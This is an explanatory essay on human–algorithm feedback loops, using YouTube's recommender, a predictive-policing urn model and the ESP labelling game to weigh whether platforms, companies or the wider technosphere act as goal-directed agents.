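# Human–algorithm feedback loops and whether they act as agents

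## What a human–algorithm feedback loop is

A human–algorithm feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs change what people do, and what people do then changes the model or which model is chosen next. Video and news feeds, much pricing software, and chat assistants trained on users' ratings all run on such cycles. Most of the software involved is a narrow optimizer, a system that improves one measured quantity in one domain and has no general abilities. Researchers disagree about whether the cycle as a whole nevertheless behaves as if it had goals and, if so, whose goals they are. The answer matters for debates about AI risk, where many people assume that only a general AI that can plan could escape human control.

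YouTube's recommender makes a good specimen, because its engineers have published a fair amount about how it works.

### Once round the loop

A round starts when somebody opens the app. YouTube computes a new ranking for each viewer in each session, using watch history, time of day and device. Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, explained this in a September 2026 interview reported by the trade site PPC Land. Within a moment, the software narrows billions of videos to a set of candidates and then ranks them.

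The viewer then clicks, watches, scrolls past or leaves. Each response is recorded, and in 2021 YouTube reported more than 80 billion such signals a day. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) uses a simple step-by-step model of this process. At each step the recommender shows a list and the user clicks on some of it. Together, the list and the clicks shape both the next version of the recommender and what the user will be interested in next. The model is symmetrical, so one can describe it equally well as the user supervising the machine or the machine supervising the user.

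Companies then retrain the model, some more often than others. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that sends newly trained parameters to the live model every few minutes. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that YouTube's model of the same name, which picks candidate videos, trains on roughly 250 million examples a day, each a video that somebody clicked. A handcrafted reward score determines how likely a click is to enter the training set, so engineers' judgment of what makes a good click shapes the model from the start.

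Around all this runs the outer loop, the slower process that selects among trained models or settings by their results. Its main tool is the A/B test: engineers show two versions of the product to random groups of users and keep the one with the better numbers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, write YouTube's arrangement as two nested problems:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimizes L(D; θ, Φ)

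Φ* = the Φ that maximizes M(θ*(Φ)), within limits on cost

Here θ stands for the ranking model's weights and D for the logs of user behaviour. Φ is the configuration: the training algorithm, the network's architecture and the definition of the reward. L is the error that training reduces, and M is the set of business measures that YouTube calls its north star metrics. Training solves the first problem in hours. Each attempt at the second takes days or weeks, because M can be measured only in live use and the measurements are noisy. The tests are needed because a lower L does not guarantee a higher M.

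Until recently, people did all the work on the second problem, running one to ten experiments a week. Wang and colleagues handed most of it to agents built on Google's Gemini language models, and the rate rose to around a hundred a week. The agents can rewrite the reward definition, but the north star metrics are given to them in a prompt and engineers still review the results. Others are automating the same work. *AgentX* (2026) describes a deployed system that proposes recommender experiments, codes them and learns from the outcomes. In *MLE Agents* (2026), agents re-engineered a search-ranking model, while people kept control of the objective, the final review and the live experiment.

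The tests reward a proxy metric, a measurable number that stands in for what people really want. Managers choose this metric and change it every few years. YouTube used to promote videos that drew views. In 2012 it told creators, in a post called *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, that this had favoured videos people clicked and then abandoned, and that more viewing time meant happier viewers and more revenue. Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube added watch time to the recommender. Later the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime". A second model predicted the ratings of viewers who skipped the survey. In 2019 YouTube was still looking for a workable measure of "quality watch time", and Fortune (2019) noted that such metrics guided staff pay as well as the design of the recommender.

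The choice of number can reverse a verdict. For long videos, PLUM's recommendations drew 1.42 times the click-through rate of the older model's, but each view lasted only 0.72 times as long. A team that judged by clicks would have kept PLUM, and a team that judged by minutes per view would have thrown it out. (YouTube tested it on several measures, saw small gains in a live experiment, and kept it.)

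Revenue pays for the next round of the loop, over quarters and years. YouTube's revenue comes mainly from advertising, and in remarks that its parent company Alphabet published in May 2026, its chief executive said that creators attract two billion viewers a day and that the viewers attract the money. Creators also run a smaller loop of their own. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator can test up to three versions of a title or thumbnail for up to two weeks, after which every viewer sees the version that produced the most watch time. The supply of videos therefore adapts to watch time, as the ranking does.

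### How selection produces a direction

In an invented example, a video service makes twenty successive changes, each of which raises watch time by 0.5% in an A/B test. The gains compound, so watch time rises by about 10.5% in total (1.005^20 ≈ 1.105). One change starts the next video three seconds sooner, another enlarges the thumbnails, and another moves the search box further down the page. Each team can give a sensible reason for its change, but nobody proposed the resulting service, where something is always playing and finding a particular video takes effort. Some of the people who built it might have voted against it.

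Real steps are smaller. On one of YouTube's main surfaces, the best of the agents' launches moved the site-wide metric by 0.06%, and at that rate the same 10.5% would take about 166 launches. A company that, by Beaupré's account, has hundreds of experiments running at any time could reach that number. The calculation somewhat overstates the gains, since the winner of a test is often partly lucky and two changes that each help alone may interfere with each other. Selection on watch time also doesn't always favour worse material. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

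YouTube's managers did choose to increase viewing time, though much of the product that increased it came out of the tests. More than a decade ago, they set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, had to defend that target before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a trial over social media addiction. He told the court that the design was meant to give people value and not to maximize their time, as Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026) reported. YouTube has since appealed the verdict, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), but it is clear that managers chose the target, whatever the courts decide about intent.

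### Amplifying, compensating and choosing

A feedback loop can move in one direction without having a goal. Predictive policing, in which software uses past records to predict where crime will happen and sends patrols there, is a clear example. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the practice as an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crime in area A and black balls for recorded crime in area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the one available officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. The area the officer did not visit adds nothing to the record.

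If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run mix of colours is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour it held at the start, so the mix need not be even. Suppose instead that a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of each colour, the next ball added is black with probability 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%. Once black balls make up 52.4% of the urn, that probability is 54.8%, and it keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the process ends with every patrol going to B.

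Crimes that residents report weaken the effect, because those records arrive regardless of where police patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, the formula in the paper gives B about 53.6% of patrols in the long run, against a fair share of 52.4%. This error is much smaller, but it does not disappear with time. To correct it, the paper proposes discarding patrol-discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit an area, so if they go there 90% of the time, the department should discard 90% of the incidents they discover there. In simulations with data from Oakland, the urn without this filter sent all patrols to the busier of two districts, whose correct share was 56.7%, and with the filter it settled near the correct figure. These results come from a model that generously assumes officers always find crime at its true rate. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020),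 in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, conclude from them that auditors should examine the whole system, since an algorithm that looks fair in isolation can still produce unequal policing once patrols act on it.

The runaway feedback stops once somebody filters the input, and this is what matters for the question of agency. Nothing in the loop works around the filter, because no part of the loop was selecting patrols in order to send more of them to B.

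A compensating loop, by contrast, detects a departure from some value and acts to reduce it, as a thermostat does when a window opens in winter. Retraining a recommender partly serves this purpose. Liu and colleagues built Monolith because a user's interests can shift within minutes, which makes predictions out of date until new feedback corrects them. But training on the same clicks can also amplify departures, because viewers can click only on what the feed shows them. Both kinds of feedback often occur in one system, and a click log alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

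Compensation looks more like purpose, but a thermostat has only one response. If an electrician connects it to a cooler by mistake, it will keep chilling a cold room. Goal-directed behaviour consistently moves toward one outcome and changes when a different action would serve that outcome better. YouTube's outer loop comes closer to this than the thermostat or the urn. If large thumbnails stop raising the metric, a later test can drop them in favour of another candidate. It is harder to say what does the choosing, because viewers, engineers, managers and test software each do part of it.

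### Purpose without a mind

The idea that a machine can have a purpose in a scientifically respectable sense goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a 1943 article by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which requires neither consciousness nor a plan. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in this sense because signals from the target keep correcting its course. A clock is not, whatever its maker intended, because its movement doesn't tend towards a final state. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) applies the 1943 definition to online platforms.

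The phrase "may be interpreted" is loose, because almost anything may be interpreted that way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later gave a way to tell when the interpretation is worth making. His intentional stance is the strategy of treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, predicting what it would then do, and checking whether the predictions are right. This works for a chess program, since an opponent can often foresee its reply, without reading any code, by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. It fails for the urn, because anyone who thought the urn wanted to patrol area B would wrongly expect it to resist the filter. For a platform, the test is what happens after somebody blocks its usual route to a higher number.

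Wiener returned to the subject in *Science* in 1960, in an article on the moral and technical consequences of automation. He warned that people should expect bad results when two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it. He also thought that machines could act too fast for their human partners to notice a mistake in time. Both concerns apply to a feed. It ranks items in a moment, while its managers may keep the same metric for years, and watch time is a very incomplete signal of what viewers want.

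Researchers disagree about what the agent is, if there is one. Cristianini and colleagues hold that it is the whole platform, a "social machine" whose components include its users. Others hold that it is the company, an organized group with its own aims that uses the software as a tool. Sceptics argue that nothing in the loop is an agent, and that competition and selection would push the process the same way whoever carried out its steps. A fourth view is that the learning algorithm itself steers the process, because it can raise its score by changing its users.

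## The view that a platform and its users together form an agent

The case for treating a platform and its users as one agent comes mainly from Cristianini and colleagues. They start with definitions broad enough to cover an eel, a company or a piece of software, then argue that a recommender and its users together meet those definitions. They also argue that the combined system may have a goal that is neither the designers' nor the users'.

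### Agents, autonomy and goals

In their terms, an agent is any system that can choose among several actions and whose choice affects at least one variable in its environment. The agent is autonomous if its own internal states and processes determine the choice, in a way that depends on its past and present interactions with the environment. A clerk who always performs the same actions as directed, regardless of the outcome, is not autonomous in this sense because somebody else chose the actions.

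An autonomous agent is also goal-driven if an observer can model it as choosing actions by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. The agent may make mistakes and may never find the best action, but on average it must do better than random at reaching some outcome, which then counts as its goal. The agent doesn't have to choose its own goal. American eels all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each chooses its actions according to its own situation. By the same reasoning, a machine can be autonomous even if a designer set its goal.

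This standard is easy to meet. Suppose viewers click on 3% of the videos in a feed that picks at random, and on 4% in a feed that uses their viewing history. The second feed wins more clicks than the random one, so by this standard winning clicks is its goal. In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo listed thermostats, satnavs and automatic doors as autonomous agents. The urn that models predictive policing also seems to qualify, because its past draws determine where the next patrol goes and it sends far more patrols to area B than a coin toss would.

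The words "some outcome" are the problem. Any system that doesn't choose at random will reach certain outcomes more often than a random one would, and an observer can pick one of them afterwards and call it the goal.

### People as components

Cristianini and colleagues next introduce the social machine, a term they take from a 1999 book by Tim Berners-Lee and Mark Fischetti. In a social machine, people carry out some of the tasks, and an infrastructure mediates between them through a standard interface that limits what they can do. Assembly lines, bureaucracies and auctions all fit this description, so the infrastructure need not be digital.

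Many social machines are not autonomous. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, a customer outside the system specifies each job, such as tagging a photo, and the system hands it out. A recommender is different because nobody specifies which video it should show. Collaborative filtering, the standard method, recommends to each user what people with similar records have chosen. It therefore uses each choice both to steer the person who made it and to select recommendations for others. Users can take part unwillingly or without knowing it.

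Cristianini and colleagues compare a platform and its users to an ant colony or a brain, in which no single part is in charge. They attribute the intelligence to the interaction between platform and users, because users supply judgments for which no algorithm existed in 2021. They also note that the system has to recruit its own parts, since it must recommend well to keep its users and needs their choices to recommend well. In their view, this brings it close to autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela use for the way a living thing keeps producing its own components.

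This shows that the software depends on its users, but a shop also depends on its customers, and few people would call the customers parts of the shop. The definition of an agent requires a boundary between the agent and its environment, and the paper doesn't make clear where that boundary lies. If the viewers are inside the agent, their clicks are internal events, and it is hard to say what environment the feed acts on when it gets a click. If they are outside, the software alone meets all three definitions. One could count the people whose past choices trained the model as components and the person now watching as environment, but then the same person would switch between the two several times an evening. The company also meets the definitions, which explicitly cover organizations. The definitions therefore allow the whole system to count as an agent, but they don't favour that view over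 treating the software or the company as the agent.

A more practical reason to draw the boundary around both the platform and its users is that predicting the feed requires studying both. Even an engineer who had read every line of the code couldn't say what the feed would show next month, because that depends on what viewers do in the meantime.

### The ESP game

The paper's main worked example is a game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built at Carnegie Mellon University and described in 2004. A server pairs strangers at random and shows both the same image. Each player types guesses that the other cannot see, and when both have typed the same word, they score points and move on to the next image. They have two and a half minutes to agree on as many of 15 images as they can. Players are never told to describe the image, but it is all they have in common, so describing it is the easiest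 way to match.

Once a pair agrees on a label such as "purse", that word becomes taboo for the image, and later pairs must agree on a different one. The image therefore collects several labels, and the later ones tend to be more specific. When pairs keep skipping an image, the system retires it for a few months.

Players of an image-labelling game want points, while the game as a whole produces labelled images. Cristianini and colleagues liken this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which guides a market while traders pursue their own ends. They regard the steady movement towards better labels as goal-driven behaviour that emerges from the structure of the game.

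They also write that experiments with the game showed that 5,000 people can accurately label more than 400 million images in a month. Nobody ran such an experiment. Von Ahn and Dabbish, in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, measured four months of play in 2003, in which 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. An average pair produced 3.89 labels a minute. From this they projected what 5,000 people could do if they played day and night:

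2,500 pairs × 3.89 labels × 1,440 minutes ≈ 14 million labels a day

At that rate, each of the 425 million images then in Google's index would have one label within 31 days. The trial was far smaller. At 3.89 labels a minute, its output amounts to about 5,400 hours of paired play, or fewer than two pairs playing at any one time on average. Having 5,000 people play at once was still hypothetical in 2006, when von Ahn told an audience at Google what that many players could do, according to Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* (2006). In that talk, he estimated that the labeling would take two months. Google licensed the game that year and closed its own version in September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

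The correction doesn't undermine the argument, which depends on the labels being good rather than on there being hundreds of millions of them. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people who had never played to judge the first six labels for each of 20 images. On average, the judges would have used 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and they found only 0.1 irrelevant. The images were chosen from those with more than five labels, which may have favoured images that are easy to describe, but the result is still impressive given that the players were only trying to match a stranger's words.

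The game supports only half of what Cristianini and colleagues say about goals. The players' aims differ from the aim of the whole, but the designers' aims match it, since Von Ahn and Dabbish set out to label most of the images on the Web and the game produced labels.

The ESP game's designers also had to protect the labels from the players. If a popular website had persuaded everyone to type "a" for every image, scores would have risen sharply and the labels would have been worthless. The designers planned to watch for a sharp drop in the time that pairs took to agree, and then to match players with recordings of earlier games until the trick stopped working. Cristianini and colleagues acknowledge that the ESP game is unusual. Like auctions, it is one of the few cases where designers can use mechanism design, a branch of game theory, to find rules that lead selfish players to produce a chosen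 result. No such method exists for social machines in general.

### Whose goal it is

Cristianini and colleagues give two accounts of a recommender system's goal. In setting out the theory, they write that the system pursues "an externally set goal", perhaps more traffic and advertising revenue, and makes its own choices in pursuing it. In the paper's conclusion, they describe the goals as "the emergent goals of the overall system", rather than those of its designers or participants, and say they may drift as new participants join.

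The two cannot be reconciled by saying that managers set a metric and the system then pursues something nobody asked for, such as outrage, if outrage wins only because it raises watch time. In that case outrage is a means, and the goal is still the one the managers set. Much of what looks like drift can be explained in the same way. A feed that gains a million retired viewers may show less football and more gardening while still selecting for watch time. The goal itself would have drifted only if the feed kept promoting something after it had stopped improving the metric.

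The first account, in which the goal is set from outside, is enough to support the claims that the platform is an agent and that users contribute to an end that isn't theirs. An agent need not choose its own goal, just as an eel doesn't choose the Sargasso Sea as its destination. The paper's more worrying conclusions depend on the second account, in which the goal is emergent. Cristianini and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable to expect a company to keep fake news off a system it cannot steer, and who is responsible if neither the designers nor the participants are in control. But if the company set the goal, it can steer the system at least by setting another. When YouTube switched from views to watch time in 2012, the results changed at once, which fits an externally set goal much better than an emergent one.

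The paper lists effects that nobody intended, including echo chambers, price inflation and reputation bubbles. These may be hard to predict and harder to stop. But counting them as goals requires inferring a purpose from an effect, and Cristianini and colleagues support that inference with a well-known maxim.

### The purpose of a system is what it does

The maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, animals and organizations. He used it in his 1979 book *The Heart of Enterprise* and often afterwards. In *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) called it a basic dictum and a better place to start than assumptions about people's good intentions. He thought there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to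 do. Cristianini and colleagues adopt the idea when they define the purpose of an autonomous agent as the net effect of its choices.

Beer himself treated a system's purpose as something observers attribute to it. A good observer, he wrote in a line that Quality Digest quotes, will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". One of his examples was a car company that shuttled spare parts slowly between repair shops. The company might see a system for tying up less money in stock, while Beer, waiting for his car, saw a system for not supplying spare parts. If purposes depend on the observer in this way, an advertiser and a viewer can each impute a different purpose to the same feed, and neither will have discovered a purpose that the feed has independently of them.

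Later users of the maxim have often made it stronger. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, advises readers to assume that a system's results are precisely what somebody designed it to produce. Nelson Elhage (nelhage, 2025) distinguishes two things that people mean by the phrase. Some mean that one should study what a system does and ignore what its owners say about it, which he considers close to a truism. Others mean that a persistent harm is evidence that the owners secretly want it, which he considers a useful heuristic that people can overuse. Cristianini and colleagues want to attribute a purpose to the system itself. Neither meaning quite supports this, because the first doesn't involve purposes and the second attributes them to the people in charge.

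In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in a post called *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*. He argued that, taken literally, the maxim turns side effects and failures into purposes. New York's buses would exist to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients would exist to cure two-thirds, and the Ukrainian army would exist to fight Russia to a stalemate. When he searched the social network X for the phrase, he found that most people just praised it as a great insight. Those who gave a specific example almost always picked a result they disliked and accused somebody of wanting it.

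In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, one of many replies to the post, Aashish Reddy argued that goals belong to individuals, who have mental states, while purposes belong to systems. He thinks the maxim works when a system's structure and incentives produce the outcome, and fails when the outcome is due to the difficulty of the task. A civil service that rewards caution will be cautious whatever its leaders say about innovation, and it could change this by changing the rewards. A hospital, however, can't cure all cancers by reorganizing. This distinction handles failures fairly well but side effects less well. A bus company's emissions depend partly on how it is set up, since it could buy electric buses, but producing emissions still isn't the purpose of the buses.

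*Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander's follow-up post on the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does", contains the pieces of a better answer. One commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed asking whether the system would readily switch if it could have the good effect without the bad one. Alexander's own argument was about prediction. He argued that a hospital will eventually adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, but that if its cure rate is on course to reach 70%, it will fire anyone who proposes a way to get back to 66%. Another commenter, Jared Peterson, observed that some systems seem to adapt when people push against them and continue towards the same end, even if no one ever intended it. Alexander accepted that talk of purpose makes sense there, but only for undesigned systems with no humans in them.

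Together these suggest the condition that the maxim lacks. An outcome is a purpose of a system if the system changes its behaviour to restore that outcome when the usual route is blocked. It is a side effect if the system stops producing it once the purpose no longer depends on it. The amended maxim would be that the purpose of a system is what it finds another way to do. If buses ran as well and as cheaply on clean power, the bus company would be satisfied and wouldn't look for new ways to emit carbon. A hospital that loses its supplier of a drug will look for another, even though a third of its patients will still die.

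The condition also helps with a problem Alexander raised about Sargeant's test. He imagined a charity whose board and donors would gladly stop paying the chief executive a high salary, while the chief executive would not, and asked what "the charity" would then choose. An observer doesn't need to answer that question and can instead watch what happens when income falls by a fifth. If the aid budget recovers and the salary doesn't, aid is the purpose. If both recover a little, the charity may have no single purpose, which seems right for an organization whose factions bargain. A full explanation would also have to name the mechanism that restores the outcome. Researchers who study AI agents have turned a similar idea into a formal causal test.

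The same exercise applies to a feed. Suppose a law bans autoplay, and both watch time and electricity use fall by 3%. The engineers' A/B tests will keep selecting whatever raises watch time, so watch time should recover if the product has other ways to raise it. If electricity use stays low because the company has bought more efficient servers, the tests will not select against the servers for that reason. By the amended maxim, watch time is a purpose of the loop and electricity use is a side effect. But managers also chose watch time as a metric. To show that echo chambers are an emergent goal, somebody would have to break them up without hurting the company's chosen metrics and then see them return by a new route. Cristianini and colleagues report no such case, so their examples support the first account of the goal, while the second remains a conjecture.

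### The technosphere

Peter Haff, a geologist and engineer at Duke University, makes a similar claim about the technosphere, by which he means the far larger network of most of the world's people and all their technology, including farms, banks, armies and governments. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) argued that the technosphere runs largely by its own dynamics, which he summarized in six rules. The rule of impotence states that most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. The rule of inaccessibility states that the large components cannot directly influence their human parts either. Recommender feeds are some evidence against the second rule, since a feed adjusts to one viewer at a time, although one could reply that it is the viewer's phone that directly influences the viewer.

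In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) goes further and states that the technosphere "possesses agency". He points out that it grew with only piecemeal planning, and that it keeps itself supplied with energy although nobody understands how the whole thing works. From this he concludes that it has more ways of behaving than its supposed controllers know about or could regulate. He adds a rule of agency, by which every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival, but says that this implies neither consciousness nor intention.

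The evidence that people lack control over technology is much stronger than the evidence that technology has a purpose. Haff's rule assigns a purpose to every dynamical system, including the atmosphere, so calling technology an agent under that rule does not distinguish it from other dynamical systems. Long survival is also weak evidence of a drive to survive, because the systems that fell apart are no longer around to be counted.

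Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, had already criticized the earlier version of the theory. They accept that technology constrains people heavily. For example, owners of fossil-fuel plants want to recover their investment, which slows the move to renewable energy. But they object that Haff describes technology mostly as influencing society, when the two have shaped each other since the Stone Age. Haff's account also leaves out that people form theories about the systems they live in and change their behaviour as a result. They cite the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and Germany's exit from nuclear power as evidence that societies can still choose.

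They also object that Haff's view is incompatible with sustainable development, since there would be little point in setting goals for a technosphere that nobody can steer. That is a reason to hope he is wrong, and Haff replies that physical necessity limits which goals people can reach, whatever their principles. The two examples are a better argument, but not a conclusive one. Refrigerators kept running with other chemicals, and Germany kept running with other power stations, so a defender of Haff could say that the technosphere only replaced a component. Such a defender could probably describe any reform short of collapse this way. A platform is easier to test because it is small enough for somebody to block one route and see what happens.

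Haff's own advice also gives people more influence than his rules suggest. He proposes a compromise in which humans support rising energy use and the technosphere "acquiesces" in directing the energy to areas such as medicine and carbon capture. In practice, people would have to do the directing. Donges and colleagues assign that job to governments, bureaucracies and other large social bodies, whose collective power over technology they call macro-agency. They add that this power arises from individuals and does not express an independent will, so they do not claim that an organization can be a group agent with aims of its own.

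## The view that the agent is the company

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that companies, courts, churches and states can be agents over and above the people in them. If they are right, the agent in a human–algorithm feedback loop may be the company that runs it. The recommender would then be part of the company, and the viewers would be outsiders the company tries to influence.

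### How a company can have beliefs and goals

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List sets three conditions for an intentional agent. It must have representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are, and motivational states, which encode its goals. It must also be able to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to fetch it meets all three conditions. YouTube seems to meet them too. Its experiment results represent what viewers do, its target of a billion hours a day encoded its goal, and its launch process changed the product based on both.

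These conditions are nearly as easy to meet as the ones that Cristianini and colleagues use. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accepts that even a thermostat can meet them. A ranking model would meet them too. List's case that companies are agents therefore needs a further argument about what it takes to explain companies.

The argument's first premise is that nobody can make sense of what certain organized collectives do without treating them as intentional agents. List supports this with examples from social science. Economists' theory of the firm treats a company as a rational agent that maximizes expected profit, and game-theoretic models of the Cold War often treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players. The second premise, from the philosophy of science, is that if scientists have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, that is a provisional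 reason to believe it really has the property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on similar grounds. List concludes that there is a provisional reason to believe these collectives are agents, though a better theory might one day explain their behaviour without that assumption.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise, because a model can be useful without being indispensable. Some economists also describe a firm as a web of contracts between people who pursue their own interests. Still, the premise is plausible for a platform. Someone who knew only that YouTube wants advertising revenue could guess much of what it would do after a ban on autoplay, and the guess would still be good if half the staff had left. Knowing the employees' own wishes, many of them about pay and promotion, would help much less. Dennett would regard such predictive success as enough to make the company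 an agent, whereas List regards it as good evidence that the company meets his three conditions.

### Members, users and organs

List's argument covers only collectives whose behavior can't be explained without treating them as agents. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, because treating them as one agent explains nothing about where they go. Cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent. Strikers may share an intention and bring about a result together, but the agents are still the individual workers.

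YouTube's viewers resemble the pedestrians in that each responds to whatever is on the screen, so the viewers alone aren't an agent. But Cristianini and colleagues count the viewers together with the platform, which organizes them fairly well. To exclude the viewers from the agent, defenders of the company view have to explain what makes someone part of it.

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) holds that human beings form a group agent only if they knowingly go along with what the group requires of them. They need not like it. Someone who takes a job to avoid starving is still a member of the company, provided they foresee that following instructions will contribute to what the company does. Ants and bees can form a single agent through automatic responses, but Pettit assumes that people can't be formed into one by "a device that operates behind our backs". His reason is that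 people regard whatever they do for a group as their own action, for which others can in principle hold them responsible.

By this standard, YouTube's engineers are members and most viewers aren't. A viewer who clicks on a cooking video isn't filling a role or following an instruction, and may not know that the click will help train the next model. Creators are harder to place because they share the advertising revenue and test their thumbnails for watch time, but many also post the same videos elsewhere.

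Pettit's assumption is the weakest part of this case, because a recommender may be the kind of device he rules out. Watching the cooking video is the viewer's own action, but it also unintentionally improves the feed. Cristianini and colleagues think such contributions make people components of the system. A defender of Pettit could say that the contributions only make people useful to the system, as a river is useful to a mill. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about what membership means. Pettit's definition at least picks out people who can be asked why they did their part.

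The ranking model counts as part of the company for a different reason, which comes from List's comparison of a group's members to the parts of a body. The visual cortex and the muscles contribute to what a person does, but the person is the one who acts. He argues that the actions would still be the person's even if an artificial agent took over the work of the cerebellum. By the same reasoning, a recommendation is YouTube's action although software selected it, and would remain so even if the software were also an agent. The Gemini agents that now run many of YouTube's experiments come close to List's imaginary case. Pricing software that competing landlords rent from one vendor fits the comparison less well, because it would be an organ of several companies at once.

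### A launch that most managers oppose

List and Pettit also argue on logical grounds that a group's judgments can differ from its members'. Suppose three managers may launch a feature only if its gain is real and its harm is small.

| | Is the gain real? | Is the harm small? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

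Although each manager is consistent, the majority inconsistently accepts both conditions for a launch and rejects the launch. If the company's rule is to vote on the two conditions and do whatever follows, it launches the feature even though two of the three managers oppose the launch. If the rule is to vote on the launch itself, the company does not launch the feature.

With three conditions, a group can even reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. In List's example, three judges must decide whether the defendant did a certain thing, whether a contract prohibited it and whether the contract was valid. The defendant is liable only if all three answers are yes. Each judge says no to a different question, so each thinks the defendant is not liable. Yet every question gets two yes votes, so a court that votes question by question will find the defendant liable.

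The problem extends beyond majority voting. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021), which rejects the idea of group agents, sets out a general result that List and Pettit proved in 2002. When questions are logically connected, no rule can accept any consistent set of views from each member, always give the group a complete and consistent set of views, count everyone equally, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. Requiring a larger majority removes the contradictions but can leave questions unsettled. With three connected questions, the majority must exceed two-thirds, which among three managers means unanimity. These managers don't all agree on any question, so the group would settle none of them.

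List and Pettit drop the requirement that a group settle each question separately. The group's judgment then depends on the rule for combining votes as well as on the votes themselves, so it cannot be worked out from the members' views alone. List and Pettit think this gives the group a surprising degree of autonomy. The same argument applies to a platform that launches any feature if watch time rises and complaints stay below a threshold. Because the rule uses measurements instead of votes, the platform could launch a feature that everyone on the team dislikes.

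### Telling a group agent from a pretender

A group may achieve something together without being an agent. Pettit's main test for agency is purposive flexibility, the capacity to pursue a goal across significantly different circumstances. A sunflower fails because it can only follow the sun. A simple robot that picks up fallen bottles and cups and sets them upright passes because it adjusts its approach and grip to each object.

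Pettit's example of a human group that is not an agent is a crowd on a beach who form a chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. That would have depended on whatever plan the individuals came up with. A company, by contrast, has established procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, which Pettit describes as "a plan, as it were, for making plans".

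Like the crowd on the beach, YouTube's viewers fail this test because they have no way to decide together what to do if the site goes offline. YouTube the company can decide through its managers, lawyers and launch reviews. Its outer loop alone is less flexible, because managers would have to give it a different metric if watch time stopped bringing in revenue.

Pettit adds that a group agent needs a voice, which may belong to a spokesperson or come from a decision procedure. When the authorized voice announces an intention, the members act accordingly, so the announcement itself gives the group that intention. The group can't later claim that it was mistaken about what it intended, which lets it make credible commitments to lenders, customers and workers. YouTube made a similar announcement in 2012, when it told creators why it would favour watch time. Nobody could have made such an announcement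 on behalf of YouTube and its viewers together.

This also suggests how to treat a company that says one thing and does another. In Pettit's account, the voice has authority only because members follow it. Suppose executives say that the company cares most about viewers' wellbeing, but engineers keep launching whatever raises watch time. The rule the engineers follow would then be a better candidate for the company's voice than what the executives say.

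### The people who decide

The British philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that ascribing a belief to a group was just an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. The voting example rules out the simplest version of this view, in which a group believes whatever most of its members believe. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a more careful version, in which a corporation carries out and partly shapes intentions that always originate in its members. Moen has defended this position in detail.

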